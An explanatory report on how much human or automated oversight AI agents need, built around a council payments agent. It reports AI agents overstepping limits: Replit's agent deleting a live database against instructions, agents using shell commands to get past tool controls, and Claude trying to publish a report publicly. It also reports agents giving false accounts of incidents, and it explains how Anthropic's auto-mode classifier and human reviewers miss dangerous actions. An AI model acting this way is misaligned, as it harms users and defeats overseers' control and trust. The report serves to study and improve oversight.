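Only some kinds of harm can be undone. Among the file incidents and attacks whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could establish, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved partial or total permanent loss. Public reports probably overrepresent bad outcomes, so an average mistake may be easier to repair. YoloFS also saves the state after every command, so an agent can inspect its changes and return to an earlier state. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the goal, and the user had to catch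 them in the final review.

Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files. The council may likewise be unable to recover money it has sent, because a recall depends on the bank and the recipient.

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no reviewer can be reached, or when the agent tries something new for which the organisation has no approval rule. If the officer can't be reached, the contractor may be paid late, so the council should name a deputy. Denial can also be less safe than approval. For example, refusing a request to cancel a fraudulent standing order lets the fraud continue. An organisation may want to decide in advance that the agent can go ahead with a few protective actions like this.

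### How an automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that replaces most human approvals with automated checks. Fixed rules let Claude Code read and search files freely, and edit files inside the project folder, where version control (software that keeps earlier copies) makes changes reviewable. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting sub-agents, go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow them.

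The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when unsure. If it decides to block an action, it reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears many of the false alarms. This saves computing because most actions pass the quick check.

The classifier applies more than twenty default block rules, such as those against destroying data, disabling security logs or running code from untrusted sources. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action. It interprets authorisation narrowly. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block this because the user had not identified that job and it might have belonged to someone else.

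The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing its decision and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching it directly. Holloran's advice for human reviewers is based on the same reasoning. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

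Hiding this material leaves the classifier unable to check some details. If the agent tries to delete job 123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up. The council would have the same problem with payments, because the correct account number comes from the supplier register, which the agent sees as a tool result. A reviewer of this design would need ordinary code to compare the account number in the payment with the one in the register.

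When an action is blocked, the agent normally keeps working. It receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The session limit is needed because an agent that took one harmless action after every two blocked attempts would never reach three in a row. At either limit, the process ends instead if Claude Code is running without a screen on which to ask for approval.

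Auto mode also sets aside any user rule that lets the agent run a broad class of commands, such as all Python programs, without approval, because such a rule would keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, which Anthropic calls hard denies. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

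### Limits in software and limits in words

A developer can instruct an agent never to delete anything without asking, or can have software enforce the limit by giving the agent a database login that cannot delete. The difference became widely known in July 2025 through an incident at Replit, whose agent builds software for its users. Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the agent, said it deleted a live database although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, a safeguard that does not depend on the agent following instructions.

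Other agents have failed in the same way. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model did not follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, but in 28 reports the instruction had dropped out of the model's working record, which software condenses when a session grows long. A model that follows instructions more reliably would not solve that problem, because the instruction would still be missing from its record.

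Software limits fail too, often because they block one route to an action and leave another open. In 77 of the reports, an agent could use shell commands to get past the controls on its built-in tools. For example, an agent that could not delete a file with the official tool could delete it with a shell command. For the council, a €5,000 cap on the payment tool would achieve little if the agent could also log in to the bank's website, so the cap belongs on the bank account.

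IMDA describes a payroll agent that works under strict limits at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential listing the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any that it doesn't allow and logs the attempt. The agent works with reference codes and never receives salaries or bank account numbers, so a planted instruction cannot make it reveal them.

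Rules in software work best where the organisation can define the forbidden action exactly. IMDA accepts that a model may be the better safeguard against problems that take many forms, such as harmful content. The council can write a rule for amounts above €5,000, but it would struggle to write one for every misleading sentence its agent might send to a supplier.

### The model's own conduct

Some protection comes from the model raising problems when nothing forces it to stop. For example, it may ask which of two similar invoices the officer meant, or report that it cannot find an order. This helps in cases that no rule covers, but only if the model recognises that something is wrong. In the file incidents where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and another 11% gave a false account of events.

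Good conduct and outside controls can also work together. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to finish its task by publishing the report on a public code-sharing site, which would have leaked it. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next.

Developers are also writing rules for how their models should respond to human control. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026 that bars its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. A model that accepts shutdown is less likely to try to get around a stop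 control. The council should still be able to cut off the agent's bank access without the model's cooperation. It can test this by cancelling the agent's login halfway through a trial run.

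## How much oversight does a task need?

How much oversight an action needs depends on what could go wrong. Most actions need something between having an officer approve every step the council's agent takes and letting the agent run until someone checks the accounts at the end of the month. An officer who approved every step would spend much of the day on order lookups that change nothing, while a payment to a fraudster would probably be beyond recovery by the time of a monthly check.

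### What makes an action risky

IMDA assesses risk by combining impact, or how bad a failure would be, with likelihood. Impact depends on how much error is tolerable in the agent's field, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, how many kinds of action it can take, and whether anyone can reverse them. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. It also rises when the agent reads untrusted material such as web pages, when an outside vendor runs the agent and reveals little about it, or when several agents interact. Access to outside systems affects both impact and likelihood, because the agent can do damage there and attackers can use the same connection to reach the agent.

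These factors help an organisation decide whether to use an agent for a job at all, and IMDA notes that software with a fixed procedure suits some jobs better. To choose a form of oversight for a single action, the council can ask about six things:

| Factor | Less oversight | More oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | A €40 stationery order | A €4,800 boiler repair |
| Reversibility | A wrong note in the accounts | A transfer to a fraudster |
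| Chance of error | Matching an invoice to an order with the same number | Judging whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine |
| Whether anyone would notice | A missed payment, because the supplier will complain | A double payment, because the supplier may keep quiet |
| Speed | A payment that the bank holds until evening | A payment that becomes final in seconds |
| Rights at stake | The layout of an internal report | A resident's claim to housing support |

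Whether anyone would notice a mistake also matters, although IMDA's list has no separate entry for it. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent that invents an inventory figure may then order far too much or too little, and the damage grows until somebody questions the figure.

Speed can be a reason for more review before an agent acts, or for less. If a payment becomes final in seconds, a supervisor cannot stop it, so any check has to happen before the agent sends it. But if the task is urgent, such as blocking a stolen bank card, waiting for approval may do more harm than an occasional mistake.

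*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests involving a person when the agent has not taken an action before in that setting, or when it has little confidence in its reading of the request. Confidence is a useful signal only if it drops when the agent is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work, while the other needed 29.6%, probably because it was better at flagging its own mistakes.

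The software company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to an agent that works without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

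Sorting requests by type is simple but can hide differences within a type. Staff can easily reverse a password reset, but an impostor who requested one may have copied files long before the next audit.

### When prior review pays

If the council can express a possible loss in money, it can calculate whether an action should wait for a person. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, and d the reviewer's detection rate, which is the share of bad actions the reviewer stops. Prior review pays when

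p × L × d > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrongful refusals

The left side is the average loss that review prevents. The right side includes the officer's time, any penalties for late payments, and the work of sorting out genuine invoices that the officer refuses.

Suppose 0.5% of the agent's proposed payments are wrong and each wrong payment costs the council €2,000. Reviewing a payment costs €3: €2 for the officer's time and €1 for delay and wrongful refusals. If the officer stops 80% of wrong payments, review prevents an average loss of €8 per payment (0.005 × €2,000 × 0.8), more than it costs. If the officer stops only 13.6%, the rate at which paid testers stopped dangerous commands in an Anthropic experiment, review prevents an average loss of just €1.36. Over 3,000 payments a month, review would save the council €15,000 at the higher rate and lose it nearly €5,000 at the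 lower one.

The break-even detection rate here is 30%. The council can also use the rule to calculate the smallest loss that justifies review. This is €750 with the good reviewer and about €4,400 with the poor one, which is not far below the most the agent can pay. A council with poor reviewers may therefore gain more from improving the approval screen than from adding approvals.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. Let q be the chance that an item is correct, c the cost of review and r the chance of an error that remains after review. Accepting the item at once has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, while reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore better when

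q < 1 − r − c/L

Substituting p for 1 − q and p(1 − d) for r gives the rule above. For the council's payments, the threshold is 99.75% with the good reviewer and about 99.42% with the poor one, so a payment with a 99.5% chance of being correct should go to the good reviewer but not to the poor one. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits items with different losses, review costs and reviewers. This is a reason to distrust a product that requests approval whenever confidence falls below a fixed level such as 95%.

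The paper also warns that high confidence in each part of a result does not justify the same confidence in the whole. If software has a 99.9% chance of reading each character correctly and its errors are independent, it has only a 98% chance of getting a 20-character account number right.

Prior review is justified only if it also gains the council more than a later check would. Suppose the wrong payments are mostly duplicates, and honest suppliers return €1,800 of every €2,000. A later check that finds 80% of the wrong payments recovers an average of €7.20 per payment checked. It costs only the €2 for the officer's time, because it doesn't delay payments or block genuine invoices. The council gains €5.20 per payment, slightly more than the €5 from prior review. If the wrong payments go to fraudsters who return nothing, the council has to act beforehand.

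*The Hitchhiker's Guide* would always require approval for irreversible actions, and IMDA recommends approval for payments. But reviewing a €40 payment costs €3 and prevents an average loss of only 16 cents. The council could let such small payments through without approval and cap their monthly total to limit losses from a repeated error.

### Errors that spread

The rule treats each action separately, but a wrong entry in the supplier register does its damage through later payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making unreviewed actions more harmful when they build on other unreviewed actions. Let a be the share of actions that run without review, c the cost of reviewing one, h the expected harm from one that runs unreviewed, and β the strength of the spread. The average cost per action is then

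(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

If errors do not spread, β is zero and the best policy is to review everything if h is greater than c and nothing otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when h is less than c. The best share to leave unreviewed is then (c − h) / (2βh), as long as that is less than 1. In the paper's example of a low-stakes agent, the harm per action is a third of the cost of review, yet the best policy still reviews about a fifth of the actions. The model does not account for mistakes that reviewers miss, so it overstates the benefit of review.

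The council would do better to review changes to the register than to pick that fifth at random, because many later actions depend on those changes.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

An average can hide the risk of a loss that the council could not survive. A one-in-a-million chance of losing €10 million has the same expected cost, €10, as a 0.5% chance of losing €2,000, but only the €2,000 loss is small enough for the council to absorb every week. For this reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint that good performance elsewhere cannot offset. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. The council can set a similar constraint by capping how much the agent may send in a day, however well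 the average payment turns out.

The result also depends on whose losses L includes. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for an operation may lose little itself. If it counted only its own losses, it would leave out nearly all the harm to the patient and conclude that reviewing refusals was a waste of money.

Some duties apply regardless of cost. A council that must keep residents' medical records confidential can't accept a few leaks just because checking would cost more than the likely compensation. Some laws likewise require human oversight for certain kinds of use, regardless of the costs in a particular case.

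People may also have a claim to a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. A resident whose application for housing support fails may want to explain circumstances that the form did not cover to someone who understands them and can change the outcome. The agent might make fewer mistakes than the council's officers but still leave the resident with nobody to answer for the decision. The resident objects to how the council decides, even when the decision is correct, so raising L to reflect the resident's distress would not capture the objection.

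### Why more review can mean less safety

So far d has been a fixed number. If reviewers tire, each additional request makes them worse at handling the rest, a problem known as approval fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An automated guard gave each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold ran at once, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer whose reliability after ℓ reviews was

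r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. When C is 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 50th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 80% at the 60th and 20% at the 90th, and stays at 20% after that.

Turan varied the threshold to find the safest rate of escalation. If the guard escalated too few actions, its own errors let dangerous ones run, and if it escalated too many, the tired reviewer approved them. The best rates in the simulation were well short of full escalation:

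| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation only shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way. Two-thirds of the actions counted as dangerous, including the 52 that only needed approval, while an ordinary day of invoices would contain far fewer. Unlike a real reviewer, the simulated one starts out perfect, but it also never recovers after a break. The labels are also open to dispute. When Turan had a model judge the same actions in three personas, the pragmatic persona called 87 safe and the cautious one 45.

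The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any real office, but the mechanism is plausible and changes how the council should use the review rule. If an officer can carefully check only 50 requests in a day and 150 qualify for review under the rule, checking a small payment takes attention away from a large one. The council could rank requests by p × L × d and have the officer check the top 50.

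*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Without such a limit, a growing queue would lead reviewers to spend less time on each request, lowering the standard of review without anyone having decided to lower it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests using people only for decision points and anomalies. It cites cases in which an agent asked a researcher whether to stop a procedure, or needed an expert to diagnose a physical failure.

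### Autonomy earned by record

After a few hundred clean payments, the council may want to let the agent pay without approval. Suppose the agent has made n payments, each with the same unknown chance f of going wrong, independently of the others, and none has gone wrong. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this probability 5%:

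(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use the same bound when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. Three hundred payments without an error support only the claim that fewer than 1% go wrong. At 3,000 payments a month, that could still mean almost 30 wrong payments.

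In the worked example with the good reviewer, review is no longer worthwhile once p falls below about 0.19%. Under the bound, the council would need 1,600 clean payments to support the claim that p is that low. A busy finance department could collect that many in a month. Ruling out a one-in-a-million catastrophe in the same way would take three million, so rare disasters call for hard limits however good the record looks.

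*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also addresses how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If 1% of the agent's payments were wrong and an officer caught only 13.6% of those, the officer would have about a two in three chance of finding no errors in 300 payments. A clean result from that officer would therefore show only that the error rate is below about 7%. To build the record, the council needs a better check than the one it uses for daily approvals. It could, for example, compare every payment in a sample with the supplier's own statement.

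The payments may not be independent either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that failures can cluster, as when a sudden change in driving conditions causes a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row. Similarly, an agent's record of handling 300 invoices in one contractor's usual layout is weak evidence of how it will handle another contractor's invoices.

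Records also need to separate false alarms from missed dangers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs which count failures without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. The council's log should distinguish a genuine invoice that the agent held back from a false one that it paid.

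### When a good record expires

The bound assumes that future payments resemble past ones and that the same agent makes them. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets out when engineers may rely on a product's past service. The environment must stay similar, and someone must record every failure. A component usually counts as a different one after even a bug fix.

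One of their examples shows how a good record can mislead when the task changes. The first Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4, and engineers tested it less because it had worked well before. Ariane 5 had greater horizontal acceleration, which crashed both the main and backup computers, and the flight failed in June 1996. The council would repeat this mistake if it let an agent with a clean record on invoices pay out hardship grants unsupervised.

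The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for roughly 50,000 hours without a flaw before the first overdose. An industrial safety standard would have required 300,000 flawless hours for its lowest level of assurance. One fault had been present from the start but appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the risk increased as they gained experience.

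A change of model is the most common reason an AI agent's track record may no longer be a reliable guide to its performance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates on six benchmarks and found that a new version can be more accurate on average yet fail on cases that the old one got right. It found no single signal that predicted which cases would fail.

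*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such failures when models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 4.8% of the judgments wrong that Gemini 2.5 Flash had got right. With another set, it got 11.5% wrong. The same update can therefore be fairly safe for one customer but disruptive for another who uses different instructions.

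A model's behaviour may even change without a new version number. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. The paper suggests that the provider changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but random variation in the model's answers could also explain a single failure.

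Greater capability alone does not justify giving a model more autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. Their reliability score reflects, among other things, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task and whether its confidence matches its performance.

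Salako and Muhammad describe statistical methods for using evidence from an old version of software to assess a new one, if there are grounds to think the new version is an improvement. They also describe staged deployment, which starts with tight limits to contain the risk and relaxes them as the record of safe operation grows. After an update, the council could rerun old invoices with known answers, lower the payment cap to €500 and require approval again for the first few hundred payments.

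### How users relax oversight in practice

Claude Code users loosened their oversight gradually, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study of its customers. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. In effect, these users moved from human-in-the-loop review to supervised autonomy.

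The numbers fit that interpretation but don't show that the monitoring catches harmful actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow or excessive. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

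Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off permission prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Across Anthropic's wider business traffic, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. By IMDA's factors, complex tasks would need more oversight, because complexity makes errors more likely. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes harder as the number of steps grows. If so, the amount of oversight people give depends at least as much on the effort of review as on the risk.

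*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that teams cope with unreliable agents by restricting what they can do, for example by giving them read-only access. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 68% of the 86 deployed systems in that study ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Based on its study, Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that policymakers should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Turan's simulation gives some support to the first claim. But Anthropic sells agents, and its evidence comes mostly from programming, where people can test the result before they release it. The council's officer cannot test a payment before making it, and Anthropic itself notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take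 considerable effort.

### Actions that people should never delegate

Some organisations bar agents from certain actions. Dayos doesn't let them change live systems or security settings. The Bank of Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, has agents draft reports on where a client's wealth came from, but leaves decisions about credit and new clients to staff. Mitchell and colleagues, whom Anthropic's study cites, go much further, arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy.

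A rule that makes a decision non-delegable is stricter than human-in-the-loop review. Under review, an agent can propose rejecting a job applicant and wait for a manager to click "approve". If the decision is non-delegable, the manager has to make it personally, although the agent may still collect references and check dates.

One argument for making some tasks non-delegable, so that a human always makes the decision, is that no practical number of successful runs can rule out a very rare disaster. A good record therefore can't justify letting an agent risk one. Another is that a fixed list of such tasks helps prevent oversight from being gradually weakened. Each loosening of oversight saves time immediately, while the loss it makes more likely may not come for years. A third is that people affected by some decisions have a claim to have a human make them, even if an agent would be more accurate.

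The clearest candidate for close oversight is a change to the agent's own permissions. An agent that can raise its own payment cap effectively has no cap, and raising it would give the agent authority that no principal granted.

The main objection to reserving decisions for people is that people make mistakes too. If an agent wrongly refused fewer patients than human assessors did, keeping the decision with people would leave more patients without treatment. People can also be too slow. A ship's crew, for example, cannot deliberate over each incoming missile. A ban on agents making the decision may also change little in practice. A manager who must decide personally, but has 200 applications and an agent's ranking of them, will probably follow the ranking. An agent that is not allowed to refuse a claim could achieve the same result by asking for more documents until the patient gives up.

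These objections apply more strongly to a long list than to a short one. A ban makes most sense when a wrong decision would gravely harm someone and a person can decide in time. Refusals of medical cover usually meet both conditions, but approvals need not be on the list. An agent could approve clear claims immediately and pass every possible refusal to a clinician. If the clinician did not answer by a deadline, the insurer could grant cover so that the delay didn't harm the patient. Dayos plans to reconsider its list as safeguards improve. That is sensible for decisions listed because of technical risks, but better safeguards don't remove a person's claim to a human decision.

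### Eight tasks

The suggestions below assume an ordinary organisation with competent reviewers.

| Task | Suggested oversight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read ordinary work files | After-the-fact review of a sample, with passwords and personal records off limits | Reading changes nothing, but nobody can undo a leak |
| Record that an invoice matches its order | After-the-fact review of a sample | Staff can correct the entry if they find the mistake before payment |
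| Send a supplier a routine query | Supervised autonomy, with a short delay before sending | The likely harm is small, and an officer can stop a bad message during the delay |
| Pay a matched invoice | Human-in-the-loop review above a set amount; after-the-fact review and a total cap below it | Review costs more than it saves on small sums |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Human-in-the-loop review, with a call to a number already on file | One mistake misdirects every later payment, and fraudsters target this step |
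| Turn down a job applicant | A person decides; the agent may gather information | The decision affects someone's livelihood, and the employer may never learn that it was wrong |
| Deny medical cover | A clinician decides; the agent may approve clear claims | A wrong refusal can cost a patient their health, while the insurer bears little of the loss |
| Use force | A person decides on any attack that could kill; supervised autonomy only for intercepting incoming weapons | Death is irreversible, but a defence that waits for approval may come too late |

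The suggestion for supplier queries is looser than IMDA's advice to require approval for messages. A question about a missing order number hardly needs approval, but a message that accepts a higher price may bind the council to pay it and should wait for an officer's approval. The software would have to distinguish the two, and a model could misclassify a carefully worded email. The council could avoid relying on the model by restricting unapproved messages to fixed templates in which the agent fills in only the order number and date.

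The last row is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which does not require a person to approve each attack. Even the exception for incoming weapons carries a risk to people. In 2003, for example, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet.

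## Do human reviewers catch bad actions, and do automated reviewers do better?

An approval gate protects the council only if the officer reviewing payments notices the bad ones. Psychologists and engineers studied how well people supervise machines in factories, airports and hospitals long before AI agents existed, and their findings suggest that the officer will miss many bad payments.

### The irony of automation

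*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what happens when a computer takes over control of an industrial plant. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator keeps the tasks they couldn't automate, and must also watch the computer and take over if it fails. The irony is that automation can make the remaining human work harder and more important.

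Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who has only watched for months may handle the controls like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. The operator also has little sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get that sense. Similarly, after two years without matching an invoice by hand, the council's officer may no longer know what a normal heating bill looks like.

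Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less attention.

If an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff, the staff are poorly placed to judge when it is wrong. Bainbridge called judging it "an impossible task". The task is harder with some agents than others. Given time, an officer can compare an invoice with an order as well as the agent can, but an officer who cannot program has little hope of checking a script the agent wrote.

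Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a possible feedback loop, because developers train models on human feedback and careless approvals could teach later models that bad actions are acceptable. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and they did not measure the loop.

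### Rare errors and wrong advice

Reviewers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated baggage checks in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same weakness, and according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found it hard to reduce. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

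In the council's worked example, one payment in 200 is wrong, so errors are rarer than the targets were in the baggage experiment. A better agent would make even fewer wrong payments, and the officer would probably catch a smaller share of them.

Reviewers also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

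In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI, but between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported nothing abnormal. False alarms rose from 51.4% to more than 80% when the AI wrongly reported a problem. In both experiments, the readers could give the right answer but did so less often after seeing a wrong one. An agent's payment request is also a suggestion, since it implies to the officer that somebody has already judged the invoice to be in order.

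### A hiring and lending experiment

People sometimes reject an AI's recommendations, but that does not make them good reviewers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, in a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues titled *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well.

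Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money based on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

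The professionals followed the two models equally often, but neither closely. Even when the grades were two points apart, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the advice every time. Yet the biased grades changed their choices. Participants without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model.

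Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. More important for oversight, participants rejected good and bad advice at the same rate. A reviewer who refuses half of all payments this way will stop half of the bad ones, the same share that random refusal would stop. Review adds judgment only if people refuse bad proposals more often than good ones.

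In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Choosing between two strangers for a few euros is very different from making a real hiring decision. Still, the experiment weakens the argument that a person should decide whether to reject a job applicant because a human decision would be fairer. The applicant may still have a claim to a human decision for other reasons.

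### Checking an agent's code

Programmers have more experience of overseeing agents than anyone else, but they still miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a result.

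In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it could not have exposed the error. For example, one task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect and did not recognise it.

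Participants usually didn't realize they had failed, and rated their confidence at four or five out of five after 34 of the 43 misses. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's view that a supervisor needs to be good at the work itself. It also suggests that practice at supervising may not be a substitute.

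A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved six people, so the effect may be smaller than it looks.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline outside the laboratory. They followed 400 people over seven months and 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

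The agents may have improved during those months, which would make more approvals reasonable. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. They consider habit the better explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This pattern suggests habit, but reviewers who found fewer faults would also have less to comment on.

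### Anthropic's test of people against software

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of human and automated reviewers. An outside research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals.

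They stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
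| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |
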